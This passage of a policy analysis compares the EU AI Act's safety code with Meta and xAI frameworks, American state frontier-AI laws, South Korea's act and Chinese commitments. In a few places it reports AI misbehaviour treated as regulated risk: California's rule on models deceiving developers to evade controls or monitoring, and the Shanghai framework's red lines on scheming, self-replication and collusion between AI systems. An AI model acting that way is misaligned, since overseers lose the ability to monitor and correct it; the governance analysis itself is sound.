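The complaint about scope is partly right, most clearly on external evaluation. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and conduct adversarial testing, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives, whereas the chapter normally requires both.

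Article 55 also does not explicitly require forecasts of the next risk tier, reports on cybersecurity breaches, free access for independent researchers, or a particular division of responsibility among managers.

Some other measures stay within the AI Act's requirements, though they might appear to extend them. Measure 4.2, for example, applies to developing a model as well as selling it, but Article 55 of the Act already covers risks that stem from development.

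Kaplan was right that some of the Code's measures go further than the text of the Act, but "far beyond" its scope is an exaggeration. The Act calls for codes that set out measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, so a code that only repeated Article 55 would be pointless. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, described the Code as detailing how to implement the Act's obligations. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents likewise cites parts of the chapter as examples of how the Act's duties are "operationalised". Since the Code is voluntary, a company that considers a measure excessive can also propose another way to meet the duty behind it.

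In a letter to Virkkunen in March 2025, Benifei (2025) and others who had negotiated the Act made the opposite complaint. They argued that the draft Code confused the capabilities that bring a model under the rules with the risks to society that its developer must then assess. They wanted the Commission to reject any Code that did not protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. They had a political interest in a strong Code, but they also knew what they had meant the Act to cover.

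### How a company can comply without signing

The Commission responded publicly to refusals by repeating that the Code, though voluntary, would be the benchmark for showing compliance, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). The second paragraph of Article 55 sets out the legal route for companies that do not sign. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, the company chooses its own methods, explains how they fulfil each of the four duties, and supplies evidence. It could, for example, rely on an internal testing team instead of outside evaluators and try to show that the team is skilled and independent enough. The Act does not list adequate alternatives, so the Code is the obvious point of comparison.

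Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, inferred from the August requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That is stricter than the Act, which requires providers to comply with its duties, but not with the Code's chapters. If Mätzler is right, a company that refuses to sign doesn't have to follow the safety chapter's exact wording but still has to match most of its substance.

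Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking developers how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, how they protected models from theft, and how they monitored how the models were used after release. The Commission therefore considers external evaluation relevant to the Act's duties, even though Article 55 does not explicitly require it. A company that ignores the Commission's questions can receive a second request, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

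### Meta's new framework

Meta and other companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates Meta's to 3 February 2025, five months before the final Code. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model in the highest risk category, "critical", and would not release one in the next category, "high". The main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That test is hard to meet because an attacker can often get help elsewhere.

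In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with the longer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the two existing risk areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, so more models should qualify. But Meta also loosened its restrictions. It can continue to develop a critical model, and release a high-risk one, if its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

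Meta's framework contains more numbers than xAI's, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily stricter. A model needs no further hacking tests if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities, Meta gives the example condition that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers try to get around its safeguards. Meta also gives a minimum score of 40% on MASK as an example for models that reach certain capabilities. If this is an honesty score, as it appears to be, Meta would tolerate more lying than xAI did in 2025.

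Meta never mentions the Code but seems to have borrowed from it. Meta will update its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Measure 1.3 contains the same test. Meta also says that updates will consider how well the framework suits its models now and over the next 12 months, which comes from that measure too. Google used the same test in its version 3.1, but published that ten days after Meta's framework. Both companies most likely took the test from the chapter.

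Meta borrowed at least as much from California. It counts a model as frontier if training used at least 10^26 operations, which is the figure in California's law and ten times the threshold in the AI Act. A model trained with fewer operations can still qualify through its capabilities. Meta also uses the California law's phrase about AI acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If Meta offered this framework as its alternative means of compliance, the Commission would need to look closely at the threshold, because the Act could cover a model that Meta does not consider frontier.

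The table compares xAI's first framework after signing, its latest one, and Meta's.

| Feature | xAI, August 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four specified risks | No manipulation | Yes, crediting the chapter | No manipulation; nuclear and radiological risks still under study |
| Risk tiers | None; two conditions for release | Mentioned but not defined | Three levels, with some test scores |
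| Forecasts of the next tier | No | No | No |
| Independent evaluators | "May" give outsiders information | No commitment | External experts "where appropriate" |
| Risk roles | Risk owners | Risk owners | Two named posts, internal review and board oversight |
| Security | Protection against non-state attackers | Security Goal covering insiders, non-state and state attackers | Baseline controls against internal and external attackers |
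| Review of the framework | "Continuously" | "Periodically" | At least every 12 months, with the test from Measure 1.3 |
| Incident deadlines in days | No | No | No |

Meta is also more open than the chapter requires. It promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each major new frontier model it releases widely, describing its tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. It published the first report, for its model Muse Spark, alongside the framework, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

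On 28 July 2026, Meta announced that it was signing a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, as PPC Land reported in *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). That code concerns a separate part of the AI Act, although some coverage treated the announcement as a partial reversal. Meta was still missing from the European Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose Code in September. Its decision on the labelling code shows that Meta will sign voluntary EU rules when it finds them useful, even while warning about "additional regulatory complexity".

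### Did signing make a difference?

By mid-2026, xAI's framework matched the chapter more closely than Meta's did. It covered all four of the chapter's risks, adopted its vocabulary and its rule on unacceptable risk, and credited the source. But this version appeared eleven months after xAI said it would sign, and two earlier versions had hardly any trace of the chapter. Approaching European enforcement explains that timing better than the signature does. Enforcement applies to Meta too, though, and signing probably influenced xAI's decision to use the chapter's wording.

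xAI signed the chapter and Meta did not, but Meta gave the public more to check. It published more of its thresholds, promised more detailed reports and set a firmer schedule for reviewing its framework. Neither company published forecasts or committed to independent evaluation of every new frontier model, which are two of the chapter's more demanding requirements. The comparison cannot settle how much a signature matters, because it covers only two companies and xAI's dealings with the AI Office are confidential. It does show that a company can adopt parts of the chapter without signing, and that signing does not necessarily lead a company to change its public policy soon.

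Meta does not seem to have objected to risk management itself. It had a framework before the final Code, expanded it afterwards, and took at least one passage from the chapter it had refused to sign. But if Meta had objected only to the copyright and transparency chapters, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later. Meta may have disliked particular safety measures, such as compulsory outside evaluation, or it may have wanted to avoid giving the Commission a detailed text to hold it to. The second explanation fits its later conduct better, because in its own framework Meta accepted much of the chapter's procedure while keeping the right to change it.

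## Frontier AI laws in American states and South Korea

If a legislature outside Europe copied the safety chapter, that would be the clearest case of the chapter spreading by imitation. Three American states have passed laws that resemble it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026.

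### What the states require

All three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report on the risks of each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The table is based mainly on a comparison that METR updated in July 2026.

| | Safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
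| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As California | As California |
| Risks | Four specified risks, plus others the company identifies | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | As California | As California |
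| Published | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | As California, with a more detailed framework | As California, plus the audit report with redactions |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators for most new models | Company discloses how far it used them | As California | Annual independent audit of compliance |
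| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Similar | Similar |

The state laws mainly require disclosure. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but leaves the content to the company. In its second *SB 53* analysis (2025), the California Assembly's privacy committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer that rarely uses outside assessors can comply by describing that policy accurately. Under the Code's safety chapter, it would have to search for evaluators and, if it found none, explain why.

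None of the three laws contains an equivalent of Measure 4.2, the chapter's rule against proceeding when the risk is unacceptable. An earlier version of RAISE would have stopped developers from deploying high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed that provision from the final text, according to CSIS.

The state laws also cover fewer risks than the chapter. They leave out manipulation, and they count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps human hackers plan an attack on a power grid would fall under the chapter but, on this wording, probably not under SB 53. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

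The state laws also cover fewer companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that the state thresholds would in practice cover only those two companies. That count is probably too low, because developers rarely publish their training computation and SB 53 also applies to a company that has only begun training a large enough model. METR lists Anthropic and Google among the companies the laws govern, and Anthropic has published a compliance framework for California.

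A developer above the computation threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties in California. It must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but California would have to change its law to cover it.

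### Where the states go further

State law has stricter publication rules than the chapter, which requires developers to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. A large developer in California must publish its framework on its website. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

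California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about its compliance. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding without the state having to decide what the promise should be. If a developer broke its own limit on dishonesty, as xAI did, SB 53 would allow a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum under the AI Act is about fifteen times as high, even for a company with only $500 million in revenue. SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, though it has not given the law as its reason.

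The chapter's incident reporting covers more kinds of harm than California's, but California requires developers to report one kind of event even if it hurts nobody. They must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

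Illinois requires the most outside scrutiny. Every year from 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company and whose pay does not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends corrections. The developer then has 30 days to publish the main findings and a redacted version of the report.

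METR calls this a procedural audit, because the auditor checks whether the company wrote and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. The chapter, by contrast, normally requires outsiders to test the model, but calls for outside auditors of the company's process only "where appropriate". A government that wanted both could combine the two texts fairly easily.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

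The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in 2024, before the Code was first drafted. It covered models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the system. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for repeat offences.

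The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, several weeks before the first draft of the Code came out. Newsom agreed that California needed safety rules but objected that the bill focused on the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favoured a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies would disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept more third-party assessment.

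Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was at first much narrower. When the state Senate approved it by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener then expanded it with amendments. According to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, these drew on the working group's recommendations.

The amended text of SB 53 is dated 8 July 2025, two days before the Commission published the final Code. It already required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The final version of the safety chapter therefore cannot be the source of the bill's basic structure. The Code's third draft, public since March, could have been, but SB 1047 had included safety protocols, risk assessments and redacted publication before any draft of the Code existed.

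More changes followed at a hearing on 16 July, and the committee's analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives a source for most of them. The committee proposed requiring companies to disclose their capability thresholds because the California report had quoted Google and OpenAI using such thresholds in their model reports. It took a revenue test of $100 million from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. It added the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger after comparing the bill with RAISE, and cited both RAISE and the California report in support of annual audits starting in 2030.

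Many of these additions did not last. By September, Wiener's bill had dropped the audits and raised its revenue threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Companies no longer had to publish their reasons for releasing a model, a requirement that had been one of the bill's closest parallels to the chapter's Model Report. They also no longer had to disclose how much time and access they had given outside assessors. In the two months after the Code's publication, the bill moved away from the chapter on several points where the two had been most alike.

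### New York and Illinois followed California

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, also before the final Code came out. That version required independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and its final text is much closer to SB 53. New York adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue, lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, and required developers only to disclose their use of outside evaluators. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect". Once California had a law the industry could tolerate, legislators elsewhere moved towards it. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents,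 which SB 1047 had also used.

Illinois legislators wrote SB 315 after the chapter was published, so they could have drawn on it. However, the law largely repeats SB 53 apart from its audit requirement, and SB 1047, the first version of RAISE and the July version of SB 53 had already required audits. CSIS says Illinois has the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California, but METR cites the section of the act that sets a 72-hour deadline.

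California's SB 53 may become the model for more American laws, including a federal one. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill with the same thresholds. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, whose section on frontier AI uses the same main elements as the state laws. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

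### What legislators and sponsors acknowledged

The official record contains one clear credit to Europe, in the July committee analysis, which states that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The analysis explains that all three emphasise flexibility about which developers to cover. The California report had noted that under the AI Act, regulators can use measures other than training computation, and a scientific panel can warn them about dangerous models below the threshold.

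The committee credited the Act rather than the Code, and only on the question of who is covered, which the safety chapter does not address. The enacted law also borrows less from the Act than the July version of the bill, which would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature each year. The committee repeated its sentence crediting the Act as inspiration in September, after the power it mainly referred to had been removed.

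The bill's supporters credited American sources. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, wrote that the California report "forms the foundation for SB 53". Its statement, reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), traces other parts of the bill to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness, and to companies' voluntary commitments. Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* says the bill enacts the working group's recommendations. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the same report and calls the law "a model for the nation". In his signing statement, Newsom also described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

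These statements are not neutral evidence, because in 2025 a Democratic governor who wanted other states to follow California had little to gain from presenting the law as European, particularly while the federal administration was attacking the EU's approach. Still, the bill's text and dates support its sponsors' account.

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to bring the Code into state law. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom, arguing that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

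California did not agree to OpenAI's request that companies get credit for signing the Code. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of California's incident reporting requirements, but no others, and only if they are at least as strict. Legislators had good reason to be cautious about giving credit for signing alone, because xAI's public framework changed little for almost a year after it signed.

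OpenAI's request also only partly fits Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect. OpenAI wanted its European commitments to replace domestic duties, rather than EU rules to bind its competitors at home. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) described the standards as national and, "by virtue of US leadership, emerging global", rather than as European. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is closer to what Bradford described, since Anthropic argued that the law would create a level playing field. But the practices it wanted the law to require were its own and those of other American developers.

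### The CSIS argument for coevolution

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta made the most detailed comparison of these texts for CSIS in 2026. They examined nine frameworks: six state bills (including SB 1047 and proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's transparency proposal. They found that all nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of at least a shortened version of the framework. Most also address security, whistleblowers and incident reports.

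The paper found much less agreement on what to govern. The texts differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count, and how bad an outcome must be to qualify as catastrophic. In the paper's overall assessment, the EU's rules covered more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law.

Caroli and Mehta doubted that the similarities came from a Brussels effect. They argued that the frameworks developed together between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people and organisations working on them. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and became a chair of the Code's drafting soon after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the working group on the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the California report. The same developers and many of the same civil-society groups, some with the same funders, commented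 on both sides of the Atlantic. Caroli and Mehta also pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. It used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the states kept and the EU lowered.

The dates support this account, but the overlap in personnel is weaker evidence than CSIS implies, because an expert who works on two texts can carry ideas in either direction. Bengio may have brought ideas from California's SB 1047 into the Code. Bommasani could have brought European ideas to California, though he worked on a different chapter of the Code from the one discussed here. The agreement among the nine texts is also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because six of them are bills from state legislatures that were watching one another, and Wiener wrote two of those.

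CSIS also had a practical reason to play down European influence. It wanted Washington to base a federal law on the states' work, and told the US government not to see that work as an import of EU-style rules. Caroli, however, was advising a political group in the European Parliament when the comparison appeared, so she had no obvious reason to deny Europe credit.

### The best case for European influence

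A case that the chapter influenced SB 53 would rest on how the bill differs from SB 1047. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include loss of control, which is one of the chapter's four risks and was already in the Code's drafts. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, the same as the chapter's longest deadline, while SB 1047 gave them 72 hours. Between July and September 2025, just after the Code was published, amendments to SB 53 added a yearly review of the framework and a requirement to describe internal governance. The bill's "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework". The law also requires companies to describe how they incorporate international standards.

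Each of these has a more likely source than the EU Code. The California report named loss of control as a growing risk, and the committee drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, when discussing it. OpenAI had been tracking "model autonomy" since 2023. The Seoul commitments had already asked companies to assign responsibilities and to keep improving their methods. Google and Meta both used "frontier" and "framework" in the titles of their policies before July 2025. A year is a common interval for a review.

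The 15-day deadline is harder to dismiss, because neither committee analysis explains where it came from. The bill included it before the final Code appeared, but Article 73 of the AI Act had contained the same figure since 2024, and Wiener's staff may have taken it from there. However, 15 days is a common period in law, and the bill has none of the chapter's two-, five- or ten-day deadlines, so the match is slight evidence even for the Act's influence.

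SB 53 lacks the chapter's more distinctive features. It does not require forecasts of the next risk tier, a set number of test samples or a minimum period for evaluators, and it has no exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". It also does not mention harmful manipulation or describe a standard attacker with a budget. A company could keep such requirements in a confidential annex to its published summary, but a statute has no such annex, so their absence here is stronger evidence that they were not adopted than it was for OpenAI or Google.

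California would very probably have passed a similar law without the chapter, because its legislature had approved a stricter bill in 2024 and the governor had promised to return to the subject. The Code may still have made it harder for companies to call disclosure unworkable, since several had just agreed to give a regulator much more information. OpenAI saw the overlap, as its letter shows, but used the Code to argue for an exemption.

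European influence could still grow modestly through the law's provisions. California's technology department must consider guidance from international bodies and other jurisdictions when it recommends new definitions each year. A company could also cite the chapter when it explains how its framework incorporates international standards.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The timing of South Korea's AI Basic Act also suggests that the safety chapter had little influence on it. The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, one week after the Code's second draft appeared and more than six months before the final text. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents,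 and submit the results to the science ministry.

South Korea's government wrote the detailed rules after the Code's publication, so officials could have used the safety chapter. But they set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in the American executive order and state laws, rather than the EU's 10^25. Article 32 names no foreign source, but its general duties resemble the promises companies had made in Seoul seven months before the vote, at a summit the South Korean government co-hosted.

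Other parts of the Korean act resemble the AI Act, which the EU had adopted earlier in 2024. The Korean act places special duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and energy, much as the AI Act does for "high-risk" systems, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The Code's safety chapter covers neither subject. Penalties are far lower than in Europe, with a maximum of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose them.

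## China's December 2024 safety commitments and later Chinese frameworks

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), six voluntary promises on managing the risks of their models. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu.

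The companies signed seven months before the Commission published the final Code, so the final safety chapter cannot be the source of their commitments. The first two drafts of the Code appeared in November and December 2024 and could in principle have influenced the Chinese text, but nothing in its wording suggests that they did. The text matches the Seoul commitments of May 2024 much more closely.

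### Who issued the commitments

The alliance (AIIA) is an industry consortium under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The same ministry oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that drafted the commitments. Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the ministry's implicit backing gives the promises particular weight. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials set a precedent by producing recommendations and an industry pledge that later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

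The companies must also follow binding rules. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Regulators get access to a model before its release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it.

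This gives Chinese regulators more control over releases than the AI Office has, since a provider in Europe only has to submit its Model Report by the day of release. But the Chinese tests mostly concern other risks, such as discrimination, commercial violations and content that conflicts with "core socialist values".

### What the companies promised

The table sets the six commitments beside the nearest passages in the Seoul text and the safety chapter.

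| Chinese commitment | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| I. Appoint a safety leader and team, define "risk baselines", manage risk throughout a model's life, and take precautions with open-source releases | Paragraphs I, III and VI; nothing specific on open source | Commitments 1 and 8 |
| II. Red-team models before release or update; test large models in fields such as education, health care, finance and law | Paragraph I; red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Commitment 3 and Appendix 3 |
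| III. Guard training data against poisoning; encrypt business and user data | No direct counterpart | Appendix 4, on tampering with training data |
| IV. Monitor infrastructure, run penetration tests and plan for security incidents | General promise to invest in cybersecurity | Commitment 6; Commitment 9 adds reports to a regulator |
| V. Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Paragraph VII; promise to report capabilities and limitations | Commitments 7 and 10 |
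| VI. Research the risks of AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Paragraph V; promise to prioritise research on societal risks | No separate commitment |

Some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is close enough to the Seoul commitments to suggest copying. The Seoul companies promised to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Chinese companies promised clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promised to develop AI that helps with the great challenges facing society, which is a less obvious thing to include in a safety pledge.

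Singer concluded from such parallels that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text, and also reported that their organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Only Zhipu signed there, but other Chinese firms had therefore probably heard of the plan well before they made their own commitments.

Singer argues that China writes domestic versions because its policy ideas last longer if people can trace them to Chinese roots. The government therefore often launches its own project before it joins an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI summit in November 2023. If Singer is right, a Chinese text that borrowed from Europe would probably not cite its source. The lack of a citation to the Code is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese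 document did not borrow from it, and the question has to be judged from the document's content.

### Baselines instead of thresholds

The two pledges differ most on what to do about models that become too dangerous. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds and, in the extreme, to halt. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic" safety risk baselines and did not mention stopping.

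The Chinese term is 安全风险基线, and the phrase translated as "realistic" (符合实际需求) is closer to "suited to actual needs". A baseline (基线) normally means a minimum standard of protection, whereas a threshold (阈值) is a level at which action is required. CAICT's 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, distinguishes the two. It uses "threshold" when describing how METR and American developers test for dangerous capabilities. Its advice that companies set a baseline at the design stage refers to a uniform security architecture and a standard that models must meet for adoption.

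The distinction is not strict, because CAICT also uses "baseline requirements" to describe OpenAI's old rule of releasing only models with a risk rating of medium or lower. A Chinese company could read its promise in either sense. Under either reading, the commitments do not specify what the company must do if a model falls short.

Singer suggested that red lines were left out because the Chinese government was relying on AI for growth and wanted to show that it welcomed the technology, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

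The Chinese companies also did not promise to publish a safety framework. They promised to disclose their "safety and security governance measures", but a short web page could satisfy that. They set no deadline, whereas the Seoul companies had until the next summit. They did not mention independent evaluators or the protection of model weights. They also did not promise to share more information with the government, but that omission probably matters least, given what regulators already see before a release.

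The December text differs even more from the safety chapter. It does not include risk modelling, estimates of probability or severity, a report on each model, or deadlines for reporting incidents. It is more specific than the Seoul commitments on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Singer pointed out that Chinese developers are especially competitive in open source.

### The revision of July 2025

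CAICT and its partners released a new version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, sixteen days after the final Code. They released it through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The new version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), has seven commitments. The first five are unchanged, according to Concordia AI's conference report, *Special Edition* (2025).

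The sixth commitment now includes assessing how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景), without specifying the fields or scenarios. The seventh commitment is new and is to cooperate internationally, including by exchanging best practices in identifying, assessing and preventing risks.

The revised text has none of the chapter's markers, such as forecasts, a list of the four specified risks, or the chapter's numbers. On loss of control, it is further from the chapter than the December version was. In December the companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but the revision dropped that phrase and the references to those technologies. The drafters knew of such dangers. At the same event, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and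 nuclear weapons.

Chinese institutions also knew about the Code. CAICT's 2026 report describes it in one sentence, as detailed guidance on transparency, copyright and risk assessment. Slides outlining the Code's working groups appear to come from a Chinese standards institute. SESEC (2025), a European project on standards in China, attached them to its newsletter.

CAICT knew about the Code but did not use it as a model. Its 2026 report advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, which is the subject of Commitment 4 of the Code's safety chapter, but the example it gives is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CAICT names the 2025 version but lists persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI had removed that category by then, so the description fits the 2023 version. The report also draws on practice at Google, Microsoft and IBM, on American and international standards, and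 on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. CAICT was thus learning directly from the companies whose frameworks the European drafters had used, and had little need for the Code as an intermediary.

CAICT's interest in foreign practice also predates the final chapter. In December 2024, the month of the original commitments, it published a report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), that openly combined international experience with Chinese industrial practice. The report proposed a sequence of risk identification, assessment and response, which any general risk management standard would also have supplied.

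### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

The nearest Chinese equivalent of the safety chapter is a guideline written by researchers, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models.

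The framework covers the identification of risks, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. It sets red lines, with early warning indicators before them, in seven areas:

- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research and development outside human control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

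The last four are forms of loss of control or could contribute to it. The list therefore covers all four of the chapter's specified risks, except that it omits radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that followed the framework would have the thresholds that the industry commitments lack.

Judging by the dates, the framework could have borrowed from the Code, though more plausibly from its drafts than from the final text. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) reports the results of applying the framework to 18 models. It was submitted on 22 July, twelve days after the Commission published the Code. The laboratory could hardly have designed the framework and tested so many models in that time, but it could have read the third draft, which had been public since March. METR also offered an example framework based on that draft in simplified Chinese.

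Yet ideas that predate the Code explain much of the resemblance. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed yellow lines for warnings and red lines for limits at the 2024 World AI Conference, four months before the Code's first draft. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West had agreed in Beijing on five red lines for AI: autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Four of those five have a clear counterpart among the laboratory's seven areas. Persuasion, another of the seven areas, had been in OpenAI's framework since 2023. The steps also follow the usual order in risk management.

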